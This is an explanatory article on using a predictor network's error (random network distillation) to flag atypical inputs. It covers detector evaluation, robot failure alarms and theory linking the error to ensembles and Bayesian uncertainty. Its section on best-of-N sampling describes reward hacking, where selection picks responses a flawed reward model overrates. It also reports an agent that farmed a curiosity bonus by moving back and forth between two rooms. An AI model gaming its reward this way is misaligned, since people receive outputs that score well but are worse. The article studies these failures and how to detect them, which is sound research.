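# Prediction error as a detector of atypical outputs, and its link to random network distillation

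## What out-of-distribution detection and prediction error are

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. A trained model returns an output for any input of the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data, and that output often looks no different from its other outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to classify handwritten digits. On average, the network assigned 91% probability to the digit it picked. They worried that a medical classifier that fails in this way would give confident diagnoses in cases that a doctor should review.

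A learned score should therefore be trusted only on inputs like those in its training data, and anyone using it needs a second signal that increases when an input is unlike them. Another network's prediction error can provide that signal, provided that network was trained only on inputs like those in the score's training data.

### The basic terms

Typical data are the examples used to train the detector and to judge whether an input is novel. For a digit reader, they might be 60,000 scans of handwritten digits. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlikely to have come from the process that produced the typical data. A photograph of a cat would be OOD for the digit reader. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish shifts that leave the correct label intact, such as typed characters in place of handwritten ones,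 from shifts that introduce a class absent from the training data, such as an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. They also distinguish OOD inputs from rare ones. A badly scrawled but genuine 7 is unusual, but it came from the same process as the other digits.

Features are the internal numbers a network uses to represent an input. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, each layer represents the image with 256 features. Features keep the information the training task required but may lose the rest, which limits any detector that uses them. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs.

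Prediction error requires two networks, a fixed target network and a predictor network trained on typical data to match the target's outputs. The prediction error on one input is the squared distance between the two outputs. For example, if the target produces (1, 2) and the predictor produces (1, 4), the error is 0² + 2² = 4. The mean squared error is the average of these errors over many inputs, and training the predictor reduces it on the typical data.

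People interpreting this error often distinguish between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, which more data would not change. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates both with an unfamiliar coin. After a handful of flips, you do not know whether the coin is fair. A thousand flips would mostly settle that, but the next flip would be just as random. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. That uncertainty is epistemic because the answer is not random and a dictionary would resolve it.

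A novelty detector is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, because the typical data provide little information about an OOD input. But epistemic uncertainty has no agreed formula. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a case where the evidence leaves only two candidate models, each certain of an answer that contradicts the other's. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest if it means disagreement among the candidates, but close to zero if it depends on how many remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself contains contradictions. A claim that a detector "measures epistemic uncertainty" is therefore incomplete without a definition of the term.

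### How to judge a detector

A detector gives each input a score. The user picks a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm on a typical input, and a miss is an atypical input that raises no alarm. Suppose four typical inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and three atypical inputs score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three atypical inputs but also raises a false alarm on the typical input that scored 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.55 removes the false alarm but misses the atypical input that scored 0.4. No threshold classifies all seven inputs correctly, because one typical input scores higher than one of the atypical inputs.

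To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of atypical inputs caught against the share of typical inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the area under it as the probability that a random atypical case scores above a random typical one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The example has 4 × 3 = 12 such pairs, and 11 are in the right order (the exception is the atypical case that scores 0.4 against a typical one at 0.5), so the AUROC is about 0.92.

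AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so a score can be misleading on its own and still work as a detector. The digit reader's 91% confidence on noise is far too high, but most genuine digits got even higher values. When Hendrycks and Gimpel used low probability as the sign of an atypical input, they separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. Likewise, the absolute size of a prediction error means little, and a user only has to know what sizes are usual on typical data.

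The score depends heavily on how unfamiliar the atypical inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a network trained on *Wall Street Journal* text to label parts of speech. Their detector distinguished words in tweets from words in newswire with an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire. For the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment, a standard detector based on distances between features reached 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. A detector's AUROC on one pair of datasets may therefore not carry over to another pair.

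AUROC also doesn't depend on how common atypical inputs are. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that it can look too favourable when they are rare. For example, a detector might catch 90% of atypical inputs and wrongly flag 10% of typical ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are atypical, it raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve is correct. With equal numbers of typical and atypical inputs, nine alarms in ten would be correct, but the AUROC would be the same. Many papers therefore also report a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

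### Reward models, best-of-N sampling and reward hacking

In language models, the reward model's score is the learned score that most needs such a check. A reward model is a network trained to score responses as a stand-in for their true quality. Its training data are usually comparisons. A person reads two responses to a prompt and marks the better one, and the network learns to give that one the higher score.

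Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model to improve answers without further training the language model. The language model generates N responses to the prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. A larger N could only help if the reward model were perfect, but with a real reward model it also gives more chances to find a response that the reward model overrates. Reward hacking means getting a high score through flaws in the reward model rather than through better quality.

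*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's quality by its mean squared error against true quality, averaged over responses that the language model ordinarily produces. That average can be small while the error on rare responses is large. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in a thousand by a full point, enough to beat every ordinary response. This adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error. With N = 10, the batch has about a 1% chance of containing an overrated response. With N = 1,000, the chance is about 63%, and whenever one is present, best-of-N returns it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

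Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect over a wide range of N. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of true quality (the "gold" reward), and reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from its verdicts. As N grew, the gold reward of the selected responses first rose and later fell. The curve fits

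R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold reward over a single random response, and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The variable d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected responses have moved from the language model's usual output; for best-of-N that divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The distance grows slowly with N. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples moves d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Gao and colleagues had settled on the formula from data up to N = 1,000 before they ran the larger test, so its far end was a real prediction.

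Gao and colleagues expect that the curve turns down mainly because the reward model's score stops tracking true quality at the extremes, which they describe as an out-of-distribution failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns that length is good, and selection then favors answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them. Noise in the reward model could cause a fall only if it were heavier-tailed than ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues show that if the score equals true quality plus independent noise, with quality normally distributed and the noise either normal or bounded, selecting for a higher score still raises expected quality, though by less than the score rises.

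This is their expectation, and the usefulness of a novelty detector depends on it. The detector can catch errors that arise when best-of-N picks responses unlike the training data, but not large random errors on ordinary-looking responses.

The fall also appears on tasks whose answers can be checked directly, without a second network to score them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-N with a 3-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

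True quality under best-of-N does not necessarily fall as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the scores, it changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Where it rises and then falls, one remedy is to stop at the peak, but finding the peak by their method requires a sample of responses whose true quality is known.

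Collecting more comparisons for the reward model also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and tested N up to 8,192. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A five-hundredfold increase in data raises that term by about 40%. For their smallest reward model, the exact form is uncertain because a curve in log M fits almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%. Growth in direct proportion to M explains only 57.1%.

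### One signal with two opposite uses

When a predictor network is trained on typical data, a small prediction error on a new input suggests that the input resembles that data, and a large error suggests that it does not. Whether to seek or avoid high error depends on whether anyone can try the unfamiliar option and learn from the result. An agent exploring a game or a simulated world can do this, so its designers may add the error to its reward as a curiosity bonus, as in random network distillation (RND), a 2018 method whose target is a randomly initialised network. Best-of-N has to return a response without such a trial, based on a score that may be wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract the error from the reward model's score, which they call "caution" and present as the reverse of curiosity. With a positive weight λ, curiosity ranks options by reward + λ × error, and caution ranks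 them by reward − λ × error.

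## How a network fitted to typical data flags atypical inputs

Curiosity and caution both require an error that is small on typical data and larger elsewhere. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to get one with little computation. The prediction target is the output of a network with fixed random weights. This output has no meaning, but it only needs to depend on the input in a fixed way.

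### The algorithm

1. Build a target network f that turns an input x into k numbers. Set its weights at random and never change them.
2. Build a predictor network f̂ with the same number of outputs and its own random weights.
3. Run typical inputs through both networks and compute the prediction error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².
4. Adjust the predictor's weights by gradient descent, which moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over the typical data.
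5. Compute the same error on a new input and use it as the novelty score.

"Distillation" usually means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another, called the target. The typical data need no labels, because the target's outputs serve as the right answers. If the target were trained too, both networks could reach zero error on every input by returning the same constant, and the score would not distinguish atypical inputs from typical ones.

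An exploring agent keeps training the predictor on whatever it encounters, so the error on a new place shrinks as the agent returns to it. For an alarm, training stops after step 4, so the predictor's record of what counts as typical stays fixed.

Burda and colleagues also normalise the inputs. They subtract the running mean from each input dimension, divide by the running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They initialise these means and standard deviations by running a random agent for a short time. Both networks receive the same normalised input.

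Many networks benefit from input normalization, but Burda and colleagues call it crucial for a frozen random target. The target cannot enlarge its weights on an input that varies only slightly, as a learning network can, so its outputs may barely change from one input to the next. A predictor can then match them almost everywhere without much information about the input. Similarly, if one sensor reads between 0 and 100 and another between 0 and 0.01, the target's output depends almost entirely on the first, and a strange reading from the second hardly affects the error. Clipping the normalized values loses some information, however, because a value 50 standard deviations from the mean looks the same as one 5 away.

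The prediction error must also be rescaled when it is part of a reward, because its size differs between games and shrinks during training. Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's accumulated bonuses. A detector that only ranks inputs doesn't need this step, since dividing every error by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. The scale does matter when the error is added to or subtracted from another score, because it determines how much effect a given weight λ has.

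### A linear example

Networks with a single output and no hidden layers are small enough to follow by hand. Let the input have three coordinates, and let each network output a weighted sum of them. The target's weights are (2, 1, −1), and the predictor's start at (0, −1, 1). All typical inputs lie along the first axis, so they have the form (x, 0, 0).

On (1, 0, 0) the target returns 2 and the predictor returns 0, so the error is 4. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the coordinate it multiplies. The second and third coordinates are zero in all the typical data, so only the first weight changes. With a step size of 0.25, it goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches 2. The trained predictor has weights (2, −1, 1).

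| Input | Target | Trained predictor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The error on (1, 1, 0) remains from the random initialization. The two networks' weights on the second coordinate still differ by 2 because no typical input produced a gradient that would change the predictor's weight.

The detector misses the input (1, 1, 1). This input departs from the typical data in two coordinates, but the gaps of 2 in the second weight and −2 in the third cancel. The same happens for every input whose second and third coordinates are equal, so the detector misses any departure from the typical data along the direction (0, 1, 1).

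A second output can expose a direction in which the first output's errors cancel. For example, if the target's second output has weights (1, 1, 2) and the predictor's starts at (0, 0, 0), training moves the predictor's weights to (1, 0, 0). On the input (1, 1, 1), the target's second output is then 4 and the predictor's is 1, which adds 9 to the squared error. The remaining differences between the target's and predictor's weights are (0, 2, −2) for the first output and (0, 1, 2) for the second. No departure from the first axis makes both outputs' errors zero, so there is no longer a blind direction. In the linear case, k outputs can expose at most k independent directions, which is one reason to give the target many outputs.

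Adding more outputs does not help detect inputs that are unusually far along a familiar direction. The input (1000, 0, 0) has zero error on both outputs, even if x never exceeded 1 in the typical data, because a linear predictor that is right on part of a line is right on all of it.

### The digit test

Burda and colleagues tested the idea with nonlinear networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The zeros stood for places an agent has visited many times, and the other digit stood for places it has rarely seen. They varied the proportions but kept the total number of training images fixed, so a predictor trained on fewer examples of the second digit still got the same amount of training overall.

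They then measured the mean squared error on held-out images of the second digit and found that it fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. The predictor could not have lowered the error by memorising the test images, because they were new. It had to generalise from other images of the same digit, as a novelty detector must to avoid flagging ordinary new inputs. The result also shows that the error is graded, so a digit with a few training examples scores between a common digit and an absent one.

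The test is modest. Its results are average errors rather than an AUROC, and averages can differ even when the errors on many individual images overlap. Zeros also look quite unlike most other digits, so the result gives little evidence about whether prediction error would flag inputs that differ more subtly from the typical data.

### Four sources of error and the noisy TV

Prediction error can be high for reasons other than novelty. Burda and colleagues list four sources:

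- *Little data.* The predictor has seen few similar examples (epistemic uncertainty).
- *Randomness.* The right answer is partly random (aleatoric uncertainty).
- *Misspecification.* The predictor lacks information that the answer depends on, or it is too simple to represent the target.
- *Learning dynamics.* A good predictor exists, but training fails to find it.

Randomness was a serious problem for earlier curiosity methods. Many of them trained a network to predict the agent's next observation from its current observation and action, then rewarded the agent for the prediction error. In a well-known thought experiment, such an agent finds a television showing static. The next frame is unpredictable, so the error never falls and the agent can keep getting rewards by watching. This is called the noisy-TV problem, and a coin that the agent could flip repeatedly would have the same effect.

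Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They built a comparison agent that used their method, except that its bonus came from errors in predicting random features of the next screen. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game repeated the previous action at random a quarter of the time, so an agent near a doorway could not know which room it would be in one step later. Training could not remove this prediction error, and the agent learned to keep earning a bonus from it.

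One earlier remedy was to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of prediction error. Predictions about an unpredictable television don't improve, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. But measuring improvement takes a lot of computation, which makes this remedy hard to use with large amounts of experience.

RND gives the predictor a deterministic target, so randomness in the target no longer causes error. Both networks receive the same input, so the predictor has all the information it needs, and the designer can also remove misspecification by choosing a target that the predictor can represent. The remaining error comes from little data and from imperfect training, which can affect typical inputs too.

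However, a deterministic target does not remove randomness from the input. If a camera image includes a patch of static, every frame is a new input with its own target output. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* that such noise can still be mistaken for novelty when the target responds to it and the predictor has trouble fitting that response.

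### Could the predictor copy the target everywhere?

Making the predictor able to represent the target removes misspecification, but it also means that some setting of the predictor's weights reproduces the target on every input, typical or not. Burda and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently powerful training method might find that setting, and the error would then be zero everywhere. They reply that the digit test shows that standard gradient-based training does not generalise that far.

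The linear example shows why the predictor might not become a perfect copy of the target. The perfect copy (2, 1, −1) has zero error on the typical data, but so does every predictor of the form (2, a, b). Gradient descent stops at the first one it reaches, which keeps its random starting values for a and b. A larger network has many more settings with zero error on the typical data, and most of them give different outputs from the target somewhere away from that data.

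By this argument, a predictor is unlikely to copy the target everywhere, but it can still copy it in some places where it has no data. Jeong and colleagues trained standard RND on points arranged in a ring. The hole contained no data, yet errors there were as low as on the ring. Some regions outside the ring had high errors, so a test that used only outside points would have missed the fault. The reply by Burda and colleagues holds for their digits but not for the hole in this ring.

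Jeong and colleagues trace the failure to the match between the two networks. In an idealised model of very wide networks, the target's output is a sum of patterns, some smooth and some fine-grained, and the predictor picks up some of them much more easily than others. The fraction of a pattern's strength that remains as error on the training data is

(λ / (λᵢ + λ))²,

where λᵢ measures how easily the predictor fits pattern i, and λ is a small constant that limits how closely it fits the data. For an easy pattern with λᵢ = 99λ, only 0.01% remains. For a hard one with λᵢ = λ/9, 81% remains, but this produces a large error only if the target contains much of that pattern. Standard RND usually gives both networks the same architecture, so Jeong and colleagues expect the target to consist largely of patterns that the predictor finds easy. The predictor can then extend them correctly into places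 where it has no data, such as the hole.

To give the target more of the hard patterns, they replace the random network with a set of random cosine waves. The bandwidth, α, controls how quickly the target's output changes with distance. In their two-dimensional tests, this change separated the data from the empty regions more clearly. Using more outputs also made the error more reliable. Its correlation with the value predicted for infinitely many outputs rose from about 0.65 with 4 outputs to about 0.97 with 64.

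A large α makes the target so smooth that the error doesn't clearly separate data from empty space, but a small α makes the target sensitive to every detail, including noise, which brings back the noisy-television problem. If two observations show the same scene but differ by independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of q coordinates, the average correlation between the target's outputs on them is (1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2). When the noise is as large as α and affects ten coordinates, this equals 3⁻⁵, or about 0.004, so the outputs for two views of the same scene are practically unrelated. Jeong and colleagues suggest using a larger α for the coordinates that carry noise, but that requires knowing which coordinates those are.

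### Prediction error as an alarm on robots

The clearest tests of RND used only as an alarm, outside language, come from robotics. Many robots now run on a policy, a network trained to imitate human demonstrations by turning camera images into movements. These policies can fail when an object or a scene changes. Engineers want a warning before a failure, but collecting examples of failure to train a detector can damage the robot or its surroundings, and no collection would cover every way to fail. RND is attractive because it can learn from successful runs alone.

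In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) freeze the part of the policy that turns images into features and feed those features to both RND networks. Changes to the raw image that don't alter the features therefore don't trigger the detector, and the detector needs little data because it doesn't have to learn to extract features from images. The target has four layers and the predictor has six, so that the predictor is large enough to fit the target well. They trained the predictor on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and only 10 for each real one.

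A single strange frame rarely ruins a task, so Römer and colleagues add up the errors over a sliding window of recent steps and raise an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. They set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses scores from past successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a simple version. They record the highest score in each of 50 successful runs and take the 49th smallest of these as the threshold. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the alarm catches, or the rate of false alarms once conditions change. It also requires separate runs for training the predictor and setting the threshold. Römer and colleagues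 used the same runs for both and report that this worked well in practice, although errors tend to be lower on training data than on new data, which can make the threshold too low.

Römer and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5. Across three simulated and two real tasks, RND alone averaged 0.67. It did best at pushing a chair (0.80) and worst at pushing a T-shaped block into place (0.55), where it raised alarms almost as soon as the run began. A second detector, which measures how scattered the policy's proposed movements are, averaged 0.74. An alarm that required both signals reached 0.78. The policy can handle many unfamiliar scenes, and the second signal helps filter out alarms on those scenes. These figures are somewhat favourable to all the methods, because Römer and colleagues chose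 each method's window length and threshold type by its results on the same tasks.

Two other studies report the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones. Both tested vision-language-action models, which are large policies that follow written instructions. Lee and Har used 6,000 simulated runs with changes to the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings. They also tested a real robot arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box and now had to do it with a black one. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) used simulated tasks and excluded some from the detectors' training. Their version of RND measures more than novelty. They trained a second predictor on failed runs and subtracted its error, so a run scores high if it looks unlike past successes and like past failures.

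| Test | Runs used for training | AUROC of RND | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Har, simulation | 50 successes per group of tasks | 0.736 | 0.866 |
| Lee and Har, real robot | 20 successes | 0.948 | 0.862 |
| Gu and colleagues, tasks seen in training | successes and failures | 0.746 | 0.823 |
| Gu and colleagues, new tasks | successes and failures | 0.660 | 0.780 |

RND's scores vary widely around the averages. In Lee and Har's simulation, they ranged from 0.542 to 0.968 over twelve sets of tasks, and both extremes came from changes in the objects' appearance. The high score is less certain because the policy failed in only 11 of its 500 runs, whereas the low score is based on about 167 failures. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, RND scored 0.887 on seen tasks with one policy and 0.526 with another, OpenVLA. On new tasks with OpenVLA, it scored 0.469, slightly worse than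 guessing.

The real-robot result is the best in the table, but it comes from the narrowest setting. The robot performed one task, the test introduced one change, and the sample was 30 successes and 20 failures. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may correlate more closely with failure there than in a varied set of tasks. A policy that handles many tasks encounters more unfamiliar situations in which it still succeeds, and each can raise a false alarm. Gu and colleagues add that RND overfits to the tasks in its training data, so it can flag a new task as atypical whether or not the robot performs it well.

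*VLA-FAIL* (2026) compares RND with a simpler measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an input's features lie from the average of the typical ones, relative to how much those vary in each direction. They performed about equally well on most of the real-world tasks, but the Mahalanobis distance needs no training and took 70 minutes to prepare, compared with 153 for RND. In tests by Gu and colleagues, another simpler measure, a distance to the nearest stored examples with the same subtraction for failures, beat RND on both seen tasks (0.813) and new ones (0.739).

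Learned detectors did better in earlier tests. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared many scores on robot policies and got the best results from logpZO, which trains a network to model how typical features are distributed. According to Gu and colleagues, RND was the other top performer in that comparison, where each policy had only one task.

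## What the prediction error measures in theory

The robot tests measured how often high prediction error coincided with failure. They could not show what quantity the error estimates, which a user needs to know to judge where it will work. Several mathematical results address this question for idealised networks. Most compare the error with Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution over possible functions) and uses data to narrow it to a posterior over the functions that still fit. Epistemic uncertainty at an input is commonly defined as the variance of the posterior's predictions there. This variance is easy to compute for linear models but rarely feasible to compute for neural networks.

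### Uncertainty about a function that is always zero

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a substitute for the posterior that takes little compute. They train an ensemble in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a random network whose weights never change, called its prior function. Training adjusts the trainable part until the sum fits the data. The members then agree on the data, but elsewhere their different prior functions still affect their predictions, so the members disagree, and the amount of disagreement is the measure of uncertainty.

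The prior functions matter most when the data are uninformative. Suppose an agent has only ever received rewards of zero. The members of an ordinary ensemble may all learn to predict zero everywhere, and their agreement would suggest low uncertainty even about places the agent has never visited. A fixed random function in each member makes such agreement unlikely.

For linear models with normally distributed priors and noise, Osband and colleagues prove that the method draws exact samples from the posterior. For this, each member needs its own noisy copy of the training answers and a penalty on large trainable weights. For example, suppose a model has two weights, each with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the data are nine observations of the input (1, 0) with noise of variance 1. The posterior variance of the prediction is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1 at (1, 0) but still 1 at (0, 1), because the data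 contain no information about the second weight.

In this kind of model, the observed answers change the mean prediction, but the variance depends only on which inputs were observed. These variances would therefore be the same if all nine answers had been zero.

Burda and colleagues interpret RND using the case where every training answer is zero. The trainable network then has to cancel its prior function on the data, which is the same task as imitating a random target, apart from a minus sign. Each output of the RND networks acts like one ensemble member, and the squared error averaged over outputs estimates the ensemble's variance. On this interpretation, the prediction error measures how uncertain one should be about a function that was zero on all the typical data.

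RND doesn't fully match the exact linear result because it adds no noise to the answers and usually has no weight penalty. In the two-weight example, one observation of (1, 0) brings the error there to zero, and eight more don't change it. An error of zero is correct for a function observed without noise. But if the real answers are noisy, as human judgements of responses are, the true uncertainty at (1, 0) is 0.1 after nine observations, so the zero error understates it. Osband and colleagues criticise dropout, a method that estimates uncertainty by switching off random units, because its estimate doesn't change when every data point is duplicated. The same objection applies to a linear RND predictor trained to convergence. An exploring agent usually avoids this problem because its predictor is still learning.

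They also object to novelty measures that ignore the task. In a linear problem where an agent chooses among actions with unknown rewards, they compare the uncertainty about each action's reward with a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the two favor different actions. A random target also contains no information about the task. The error in predicting it is a good guide to uncertainty about a reward only if similar inputs have similar rewards and produce similar outputs from the random network.

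### An estimate that errs on the high side

In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues study the same procedure of fitting predictors to functions drawn from a prior. They prove that the resulting estimates are conservative, meaning they never underestimate the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm.

A general property of squared error explains why. Draw a target function from the prior and observe its values on the typical data. At a new input, let μ and v be the posterior mean and variance of the target's value. If the predictor outputs a, its expected squared error is

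v + (a − μ)².

The second term cannot be negative, so the expected error is at least v no matter how the predictor was trained. In the two-weight example, v is 1 at (0, 1). A predictor whose second weight stays at 0 has an expected error of 1, and one whose second weight keeps a random starting value of variance 1 has an expected error of 2.

The bound applies to the average over random targets, so the error for a particular pair of networks can fall below it, as it did for the input (1, 1, 1) in the earlier linear example. The bound also assumes that the target was drawn from the Bayesian algorithm's prior. With a different prior, the posterior variance could be larger than the average error.

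Ciosek and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge to zero as data accumulate. This matters because an estimate that was always enormous would still be conservative, since it would never be too low. For an alarm, conservative estimates help prevent misses, and convergence helps prevent false alarms.

They tested the method on standard image tasks, for both OOD detection and calibration, which is how well the stated uncertainty matches the actual rate of mistakes. They report that it outperformed deep ensembles, a common standard of comparison. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained alike from different random starts, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. It takes a lot of compute because every network needs its own training run.

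### The link to deep ensembles

In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) find an exact relation between the two methods for infinitely wide networks. Each weight in a very wide network needs to change only slightly for the output to fit the data, so the network trains almost like a linear model. A fixed function called the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, t), determines how much a correction at input t changes the output at input x.

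The simplest case has a single typical input, t. Let ρ = Θ(x, t)/Θ(t, t) be the fraction of a correction at t that carries over to x, and let e₀ be the difference between predictor and target before training. Training removes all of e₀(t) at t, and it removes ρ times that amount at x. The remaining error is

e(x) = e₀(x) − ρe₀(t).

This is zero at x = t. At an input unrelated to t, ρ is zero, so the initial error remains. With many typical inputs, the formula has the same form, with matrices in place of ρ.

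Now take a deep ensemble trained on real labels. The labels shift every member's prediction at x by the same amount, so they don't affect the disagreement. A member whose output before training was f₀ ends up f₀(x) − ρf₀(t) away from the ensemble's average. This is the RND formula with one random function in place of the difference between two. If all the networks have the same architecture and the same random initialisation, the RND error has twice the variance, and half the expected squared error equals the ensemble's variance. (One corollary in the paper omits the half, but its proof and the later theorem include it.)

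For example, suppose that untrained outputs have variance 1, that outputs at x and t have a correlation of 0.9, and that ρ is also 0.9. The ensemble's variance at x is 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19, and the expected RND error is 0.38. At an input unrelated to t, the variance is 1 and the expected error is 2.

These are averages over random initialisations, but a user has only one trained pair of networks. Averaging over K outputs makes that pair more reliable. Zanger and colleagues show that in the infinite-width limit the outputs are independent of each other even though they share hidden layers. It follows that

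½ × (1/K) × (e₁² + … + e_K²) has the distribution (σ²/K) × χ²(K),

where σ² is the variance of an infinite ensemble at that input and χ²(K) is the chi-squared distribution, the sum of K squared standard normal variables. The sample variance of an ensemble with K + 1 members has exactly the same distribution. The ensemble needs the extra member because it has to estimate its own mean, whereas the RND errors are known to have mean zero. Two networks with K outputs therefore provide as much information about uncertainty as K + 1 separately trained networks.

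The chi-squared distribution has a relative standard deviation of √(2/K). The last column of the table compares two inputs with independent errors, one with twice the ensemble variance of the other.

| Outputs K | Relative standard deviation | Chance that the error is under a tenth of its mean | Chance that the two inputs are ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141% | 25% | 39% |
| 8 | 50% | 0.08% | 17% |
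| 128 | 12.5% | practically zero | under 0.01% |

These probabilities are over new draws of the random networks. Once the networks are trained, a blind spot is fixed, and nearby inputs tend to share it.

The equivalence also means that RND fails on the same inputs as a deep ensemble with the same architecture. If the networks that Jeong and colleagues tested were wide enough for this theory to apply, the members of an ensemble of them would also agree in the empty hole of the ring, and the ensemble would miss the same inputs. Jeong and colleagues attribute the fault to the shared architecture, which the equivalence requires. Their cosine-wave target therefore breaks the link with ensembles, but it may detect more atypical inputs.

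### A target that makes the error Bayesian

A deep ensemble's variance is generally not a posterior variance. In the example with one typical input, let r be the correlation between untrained outputs at x and t, which need not equal ρ. The ensemble's variance is then

1 + ρ² − 2ρr = (1 − r²) + (ρ − r)².

The term 1 − r² is the posterior variance for a prior that matches the untrained networks. The other term is the excess over this variance, which arises because training generalises differently from the prior. With ρ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the ensemble's variance is 0.37 and the posterior variance is 0.36. The excess is never negative, as the result of Ciosek and colleagues would suggest.

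Zanger and colleagues remove the mismatch by changing the target. For each weight outside the last layer, they compute how sensitive the predictor's initial output is to that weight and multiply the result by a number from a second random set. The new target is the sum of these products. It leaves out the last layer because the predictor's random initial output already includes that layer's contribution. Together, the target and the initial output give the initial error a covariance equal to Θ, so the same kernel describes both the prior and the training.

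The variance of the trained error is then exactly the posterior variance of an infinitely wide network with Θ as its prior, without the factor of one half. Each output's error is also a random draw from that posterior, shifted to have mean zero. Adding it to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a posterior sample, so one model with K outputs can supply up to K samples.

These results require an infinitely wide network, a fixed dataset, and training to convergence on all the data at once in infinitesimally small steps. Under these conditions the network never learns new features, although practical networks do. The fixed dataset also excludes agents that keep collecting experience. Zanger and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to either case.

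An experiment with finite networks used a small synthetic problem with 10 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs, each consisting of three normally distributed numbers. It compared an ensemble of 512 two-layer networks with one RND model that had 512 outputs, and did the same for the Bayesian versions. The gap between ensemble variance and RND error fell sharply as the networks became wider. Agreement could not be perfect, because with 512 outputs chance alone gives the RND error a relative standard deviation of about 6%.

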